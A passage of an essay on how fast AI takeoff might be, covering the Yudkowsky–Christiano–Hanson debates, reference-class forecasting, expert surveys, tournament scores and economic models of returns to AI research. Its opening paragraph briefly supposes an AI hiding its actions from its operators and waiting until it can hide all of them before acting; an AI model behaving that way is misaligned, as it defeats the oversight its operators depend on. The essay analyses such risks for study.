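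A threshold can also lie in the world around the AI. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of them, and then it might act at once. Faster vaccine design would make little difference if approval and manufacturing took most of the time. Yudkowsky expected rules and bureaucracy to keep AI from doubling world output, and growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ended the world.

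Gradual progress in a technology can produce a sudden jump in a record, as in AI Impacts' data on the fastest Atlantic crossings. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't affect this record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight at an average of 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump would have seemed sudden to people following only the crossing record, but anyone following the range of aircraft could have seen it coming. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict when a technology will cross a threshold if they know what the threshold depends on, but for AI they mostly don't know this.

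### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky considered human evolution the best evidence for a jump. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, perhaps 95% of it, but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains can also build nuclear power stations. Evolution can't have added very many genes in the time available. He concluded that there must be at least one place in the space of possible minds where a small change brings a huge gain in generality.

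Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and may have made smooth progress on those traits. The ability to do science was a side effect, and progress on a trait that isn't being selected for can easily be abrupt. AI developers are aiming for usefulness, so if a little more generality made a system much more useful, they would add it early, even if doing so was somewhat slower or more expensive. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would then be far more capable than a real one.

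Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it explains why AI might not repeat the human jump, but gives no reason to think that the path to general intelligence is smooth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* states that the analogy works only if there are simple changes that would improve neural networks as much as simple changes improved chimpanzees. If only complicated changes would have that effect, researchers would be unlikely to find them by accident.

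The analogy shows that such jumps are possible, but it is of very little help in estimating how long they would take, because nothing in biology determines which span of evolution to use for comparison. Yudkowsky described the last 10,000 years, in which people went from poor tools for improving their own thinking to building AI, as an eyeblink for evolution. If we take those years as a fraction of the six million or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and apply that fraction to seventy years of AI research, the equivalent period is about six weeks. If we use the roughly 600 million years of animal evolution instead, it is ten hours.

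Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely because they could pass on what they learned, and culture improves much faster than genes do. AI research already moves at the speed of culture because human researchers do it. AI may speed it up further, but it can't repeat the gain that came from switching from genetic to cultural improvement.

### Language models since 2020

Yudkowsky thought a whole set of abilities had seemed to appear at once with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. But GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so its scale had jumped too. Christiano made a similar argument about board games. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's leap. He expected progress to be fastest where people had spent little before, as when Go went from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He expected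 less room for such leaps once the AI industry had already invested heavily.

Christiano's forecast for programming has held up well. In 2021 he thought OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, was not yet useful, and he predicted that a series of slightly better assistants would eventually speed up coding a great deal. Coding assistants did improve model by model, and the length of task they could handle grew steadily enough for the AI Futures Project to base a forecast on it. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have also risen without any jump close to ten years' worth of progress.

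AI's progress in mathematics looks gradual or sudden depending on the measure. Its olympiad results improved steadily from a silver medal in 2024 to full marks in 2026, but its record on major open problems improved sharply within 2026. OpenAI chose when to publish its large batch of October results, so the ability emerged less abruptly than that batch suggests. Even so, AI went from producing almost no important new mathematics to producing a great deal of it in about half a year.

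Compounding errors can produce this pattern. Suppose a proof needs 500 correct steps in a row. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fewer than one such proof in a hundred, but at 99.9% it will complete about six in ten. Real models can check and repair their work, so this only illustrates how a small gain on a benchmark can make the difference between failing at a job and doing it.

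This fits both Christiano's view that AI improves smoothly and Yudkowsky's view that its effects may be abrupt. It doesn't show the leap Yudkowsky feared most, from systems of modest importance straight to one that nobody can control.

Christiano's economic prediction looks less likely to hold. If a one-year doubling of world output began at the end of 2030, his prediction would require output to have doubled over the previous four years, so it would have to grow about 19% a year starting now. The world economy is growing far more slowly. So either very rapid growth is still years away, or the prediction will fail, which he came to think was about as likely as not.

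### Why a smooth takeoff can still take a year or two

Christiano never claimed that continuity would make takeoff long. In the 2018 essay he said the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, separates a jump at human level from an intelligence explosion and sorts the three positions like this:

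| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jump around human level, before self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced AI spread across many projects | No | Yes | Yes |

In the 2021 conversation, Christiano estimated how fast AI would be improving when it contributes as much to progress as people do. He thought its impact would take about a year to double at that point, rather than weeks. If AI's contribution has been growing smoothly, he reasoned, it will overtake the human contribution while still improving at something like its earlier pace. For the doubling time to be ten seconds, AI would have to be improving unrecognisably fast before it overtook people, and he saw no reason why it would not overtake them sooner.

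After that, feedback could shorten each step. Christiano described AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again after six months, and again after three. If the pattern continued, the later doublings would all fit into one year. Adding the year or so before the first doubling gives a takeoff of about two years. Throughout that time, each AI would follow one that was only slightly worse.

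Davidson's model also has no jumps. In it, AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in about three years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year.

Christiano allowed one exception. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and later changed their minds, AI's contribution could jump from almost nothing to more than everyone else's.

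Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find the crossing point. He asked exactly when human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how much results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky called the first a "cool thing to measure" but wasn't convinced it would tell them anything important.

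## Which past cases count as similar, and how forecasters have scored

Economic growth, games and past inventions suggest different speeds for takeoff, so a forecaster who wants a single answer has to decide which is most like AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about how to make that choice for nine years when Bostrom's book came out.

### Hanson's outside view

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future singularity imagined the details of how it would happen. He thought errors build up quickly in such stories, so he tried to see how far he could get with past cases alone. He used four past transitions to faster growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double in between a week and a month.

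He also used the series to forecast who would gain. With each new kind of growth, the first adopters had a smaller lead over everyone else, partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected the next transition to cause only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

Hanson warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, as they had for internet companies during the dotcom boom. The warning is fair, but some cases are exceptions, and it doesn't help anyone tell a good reason from an excuse.

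### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky had rejected this sort of forecast three years earlier. Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning they behave like repeated draws from one source. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people usually chose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

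In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky described three situations that call for different methods. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they can predict how each part will behave. Someone forecasting when a project will finish should use the record of similar projects, because people are too optimistic about their own plans. But he thought both methods fail for something new whose underlying causes differ from those of anything before it. In that case, he thought the best a forecaster can do is take what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one side.

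Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If much better minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. He would not say by how much, or whether growth would still be exponential.

This is a serious limitation for forecasting how long takeoff will take. "Things should speed up here" is compatible with a takeoff of either a month or ten years. Yudkowsky needs something stronger than the weak inside view to favour the month.

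Hanson's forecast also depended on a judgement about causes. He told Yudkowsky that the chance of the series of growth modes breaking down was between a quarter and a half. He couldn't have got this figure from the series itself, which has only four members. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

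### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later objected, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that people were using the phrase “outside view” to end arguments, but he accepted the experiments behind the method. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, as they said they usually did.

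These students would have made better predictions by ignoring their plans and using their own past record. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after already seeing many drawn from it. He thought self-improving AI had no comparable set of past cases, and that nothing in the experiments showed that someone who has compared AI with farming should stop considering other arguments.

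People also disagreed about which reference class to use. One blogger had put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. That class suggests that nothing will happen. Hanson put it among accelerations in growth, which suggests a transition lasting a few years. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design, after which any forecast based on the past would have been far too cautious. His class suggests a complete break with earlier trends. He called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and pointed out that after the event everyone will be able to say which class was right.

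Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differed only in degree, with outside views relying on simple concepts that many people have found useful, and inside views on less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how useful the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been for prediction. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually kept the argument open, but still thought the 2008 post had made disagreement look like showing off.

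Hanson was right that Yudkowsky's concepts had no record of successful forecasts, and Yudkowsky was right that Hanson could not justify his choice of reference class without arguing about causes.

### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises even when data are plentiful. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers, runners and women of her age all have different survival rates, and she belongs to all three groups.

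The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But the insurer might have reliable figures for smokers and for runners, and none for smokers who run. If it narrows the class far enough, only the woman herself is left, and her lifespan isn't known yet.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem arises not only when probability is defined as a frequency but also under other interpretations, except those that give almost no guidance about what to believe. He proposed treating every probability as relative to some condition. The woman's chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes can then differ from her chance given that she runs without any contradiction, but the insurer still doesn't know what to charge.

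The insurer can look for records of smokers who run, but a takeoff forecaster can't collect more cases of takeoff, and so has to choose between reference classes by arguing about which similarities matter.

### What the experiments support

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people should stop using the phrase "outside view." He had noticed people applying it to reference-class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's forecast of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

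Kokotajlo liked all these methods in the right circumstances, but he objected that people were using the good evidence for reference-class forecasting to justify the others. For instance, someone who doubles a forecast because "things take longer than people expect" is correcting for a bias by intuition rather than looking up how long similar things took, as the original research recommended.

Kokotajlo also quoted someone who claimed that any attempt to understand a takeoff must use the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would need past takeoffs to draw on.

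One reviewer of the post thought banning the two terms went too far, because people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody wants to give those words up. Another commenter kept using both terms to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how reliable a particular argument is.

In Kokotajlo's more specific terms, AI Impacts' study of 38 technology trends comes closest to real reference-class forecasting, although its researchers set out to find jumps. Roodman's curve is trend extrapolation. Hanson's growth modes are an analogy with a few earlier transitions, so experiments on shopping and homework give very little support to his doubling time of a week to a month.

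### Combining classes: an invented example

A forecaster who can't choose one reference class might average the estimates from several. Suppose the estimated chance of takeoff within two years of human-level AI is 5% based on games, 60% based on past accelerations in economic growth, and 20% based on jumps in technology. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the combined forecast depends on the weights.

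| Weight on games (5%) | Weight on growth (60%) | Weight on technology (20%) | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% |

The same data can give 19% or 41%, depending on how the reference classes are weighted. A forecaster who puts most weight on growth must think AI will change production across the whole economy, as farming and industry did. One who puts most weight on games probably thinks human researchers will continue to determine how fast AI improves. The weights are conceptual judgements about what causes AI progress, even though every number they multiply comes from a reference class.

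Equal weights aren't neutral either. If the forecaster splits games into board games and video games, each at 5%, the average of the four classes is 22.5% instead of 28%. The method of averaging also matters. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 21% for the original three classes.

Averaging works better when the classes roughly agree. If all three gave between 15% and 25%, any weighted average would also fall in that range. Kokotajlo objected to making a habit of weighting by intuition. He said this was not the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments made the outside view popular.

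### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey lets many experts choose their own weights and then combines their answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and asked about takeoff directly. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked experts to assume that such AI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

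AI Impacts asked similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, compares the three sets of answers. The table gives median probabilities from both series.

| Survey and group | Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% |
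| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | About 214 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 282 | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall figure for thirty years depends heavily on who answered. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a specialised field that aims to build general intelligence. The median answer was 90% in that field and 50% among the leading experts. About two thirds of the answers came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

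AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It emailed people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of the 18,459 it could reach replied. Each respondent answered only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, so fewer than 300 gave a forecast for superintelligence.

The two series measure different intervals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes in its account of the 2016 survey that AI Impacts set a more demanding starting point, at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its end point was AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions. Vastly cheaper AI also counted, so an AI no smarter than its predecessor could qualify by costing much less to run.

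In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that an AI that could do everything better than people would already be vastly better on the first day. That isn't quite true by definition, since it could be only slightly better at some tasks. But such an AI would clearly be close to the survey's end point, and it is odd that the median respondent gave it only a 10% chance of getting there within two years.

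Taken at face value, the 2023 answers imply a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition. A straight line between 10% at two years and 60% at thirty reaches 50% at about 24 years. Yet respondents took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. When AI Impacts asked some of them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, 29% said it was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% about even, and 47% unlikely or quite unlikely.

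Answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same. Because the group's answers differ by 69 years, they are not a precise guide to what would happen in the two years after such a milestone.

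The two-year median stayed at 10% in all three surveys, although the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Perhaps respondents thought better language models were irrelevant to takeoff speed. Or 10% may be what people write when something seems unlikely but not absurd.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). One question described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. After a reader objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030.

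Predicting what share of colleagues will choose "rapid" is different from predicting the chance that most of them will. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23%, while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". The scenario also describes AI in a particular year, so the answers don't show how long experts think takeoff will last.

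For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and AI development until it could act as an autonomous AI developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that point, which is about where the AI Futures Project and METR start measuring takeoff.

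More facts about current AI may not settle such disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, including how fast AI's abilities would grow, and seldom over present facts.

### The 2022 tournament

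Nobody can yet check the answers in most of these surveys. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The best exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

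Some questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests by mid-2025. The institute later calculated how much probability each group had given to results as good as the actual ones.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
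| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On average, the superforecasters assigned a 9.7% probability to the outcomes that occurred, while the experts assigned 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

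Professional forecasters had made a similar mistake a year before the tournament. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on the MATH test in June 2022. The combined forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

The institute's newer panel also underestimated AI in mathematics. Its members estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The journalist Bazir reports a figure of 20% by 2030.

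OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the survey closed, Quanta Magazine reported. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and two Lean organisations certified the proof, according to International Business Times. If the experts had spread their 20% probability evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given the first year only 4% or 5%. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but this was the same kind of error as in 2022, and in the same direction.

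Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too cautious about AI, so correcting for one error can lead to the other. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll in which 17% of computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence in about 20 years. At a 2006 conference, 81% of those who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

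### Whether theory did better

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so the tournament is some evidence that knowledge of AI was more useful than base rates for these questions. But comparing the two groups is an imperfect test of the two methods, because superforecasters also consider the details of a case and many of the experts had no theory of self-improving AI. Across all the tournament's questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

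The olympiad is also a small test of people who do have such theories. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky did better, though he also thought it unlikely. Christiano's figure was close to the tournament experts', so expecting smooth progress gave him no clear advantage over them.

Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year scenario for AI up to 2026, in which he foresaw a boom in chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. His success is good evidence that detailed reasoning about AI can beat vague scepticism. It is weaker evidence for theory-led forecasts in general, since people remember his scenario partly because it turned out well and rarely score the ones that didn't.

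A different reference class might also have made the superforecasters more accurate. A forecaster who compared the olympiad with chess would have expected decades of slow improvement, while one who compared it with ImageNet, where machines crossed the human range in three years once large neural networks worked, would have expected a gold medal around 2025. ImageNet looks like the obviously better comparison now, but choosing it in 2022 required believing that language models would keep improving at mathematics.

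### From test scores to takeoff

The four AI results in the tournament are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the rapid improvement in language models after 2022 drove all of them. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have got all four wrong.

The superforecasters' median forecast for olympiad gold was ten years too late, which suggests that human-level AI may also come sooner than they expect. That error concerns when AI reaches a milestone, so it doesn't directly imply that the stage after that will be short. But people who consistently underestimate AI progress may well underestimate its pace during takeoff too. Their record is a reason to give their forecasts of a slow takeoff less weight, though it isn't enough to produce a better estimate.

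The tournament offered little sign that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to larger questions. Participants who forecast the near future more accurately were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others, so their accuracy on questions such as test scores did not help settle that long-range disagreement.

These scores, like the game records, are limited because people did most of the research behind the results. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about every benchmark until AI takes over that research and still disagree about whether the following year would bring steady progress or an explosion.

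A few theory-led forecasts cover that period. *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander's announcement of a scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo and others in 2025, describes AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates. Nobody can score the predicted length of that takeoff until AI reaches human level, and even then there will be only one result.

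## How returns to research and bottlenecks set the speed

Bostrom did not measure how quickly AI gets harder to improve, but economists have estimated something close to this for other technologies by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it. Researchers now apply the same method to AI, focusing on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while new chips take years to make (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

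These researchers usually measure software progress by efficiency, meaning how little computation an AI needs to reach a given level of performance. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### The research equation

Most of the new models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

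dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress when they work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

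The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can keep doubling efficiency in the same length of time. If β is 1, each doubling takes that team twice as long as the last.

When people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

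growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient, which is more than enough to double the research again at the same pace. If r is below 1, each round of progress adds too little research to keep up the pace.

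Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.07. If λ is 0.35, r is 0.7 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.90. After ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, progress is twice as fast as at the start in the first case and about a third as fast in the second.

So an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a short takeoff. The speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes and on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were twice as large, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 1.15 instead of 1.07. In Bostrom's equation, the growth exponent corresponds to 1 + λ − β.

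### Estimates of r

Ideas get harder to find in many fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that sustaining the same rate of progress in areas such as computer chips and farming took far more research than it used to. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cited against Bostrom comes from this paper.

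It is tempting to conclude that AI research would slow down once AI took it over, but the chip figures don't support this. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes r about 5. Ideas for better chips got much harder to find, and each doubling of effort still bought several doublings of performance. Chips didn't explode because they did very little of the research on the next generation of chips. (This r is also higher than it would be for labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes equipment.)

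For software, r seems to be much closer to 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from computer chess in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Parker Whitfill, covers language models and computer vision.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that software alone could plausibly make progress accelerate even if hardware stayed fixed. In a second Forethought paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how fast and how large such an explosion would be. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected estimates from both papers and added a new one.

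| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Several measures of AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

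Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The studies also share some data and methods, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent measurements.

Tadepalli's calculation shows why the ranges are so wide. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and that the staff of leading AI companies doubles about 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

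But estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Judging by the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on science questions, efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. With the same staff growth, r would be about 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate of tenfold growth a year for all software improvements together, which would make r about 2.7.

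At the other extreme, Tadepalli cites an estimate from a study that counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones. These made AI about 2.6 times as efficient over eleven years, which would make r only 0.1. Most of the gains the study measured came from changes such as the transformer, which help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. Companies might never have discovered or benefited from these changes if their computing power had stayed constant.

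This is a serious problem for forecasts of a software explosion, which assume that computing power stays roughly constant. Some of the progress credited to researchers in past estimates of r may have depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates too high, but they also point to omissions that would make them too low, such as improvements to models after their main training.

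### The Cambridge estimate

Chan and colleagues' paper comes from a programme at the University of Cambridge. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's work.

They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

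Most of the acceleration in those 17 months would come near the end, so they would contain less progress than "ten times faster" might suggest. The nine doublings in that period would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the acceleration would save about two years. But in the equation, the rest of the explosion follows almost immediately, and efficiency becomes infinite in month 19.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r fell below 1 after only five doublings, progress would peak at less than four times today's pace. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how much further software can improve, which we can't infer from past growth rates.

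The value of λ is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli and others assume that λ can't exceed 1. Growing computing power may explain this too, since it would make the extra researchers look more productive than they were. The table keeps the 4.5-month starting point and changes the other inputs.

| r | λ | β | Doublings needed | Time until progress is ten times faster |
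|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months |
| 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 51 | 7.6 years |

Lowering λ to 1 makes little difference if r stays the same. Using Tadepalli's r matters far more, because efficiency would then have to double 51 times, a rise of about two quadrillion-fold, and software would very probably reach its limits first. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth also implies that the first doubling would take about nine months, which would make all the times in the table twice as long.

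The calculation leaves out the huge jump in research effort that full automation would bring before the first doubling began, which should make progress faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

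Taken literally, the equation with λ at 1.40 implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations only where growth was a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. Something other than labour would have to limit progress, and computing power for experiments is an obvious candidate.

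### Too many researchers for the computers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional computers, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

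How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. A σ of 0 means they can't make up for it at all. A common formula for combining compute, C, and labour, L, with equal weights is:

effort = [½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

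If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to:

effort = 2 / (1/C + 1/L)

Suppose C and L both start at 1, so effort is 1. Ten times as many researchers raise effort to 1.82, and a hundred times as many raise it to 1.98. Even a million times as many leave it just below 2, because 1/L is already close to zero. The company can't do more than twice as much research without buying more compute, however many AI researchers it adds. If λ is 1, progress can't get more than twice as fast either, apart from any change in how hard ideas are to find.

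A small error in σ can change the estimated cap on the speed-up from modest to enormous. The cap is 4 if σ is two-thirds, 16 if σ is 0.8 and 512 if σ is 0.9. There is no cap if σ is 1 or above.

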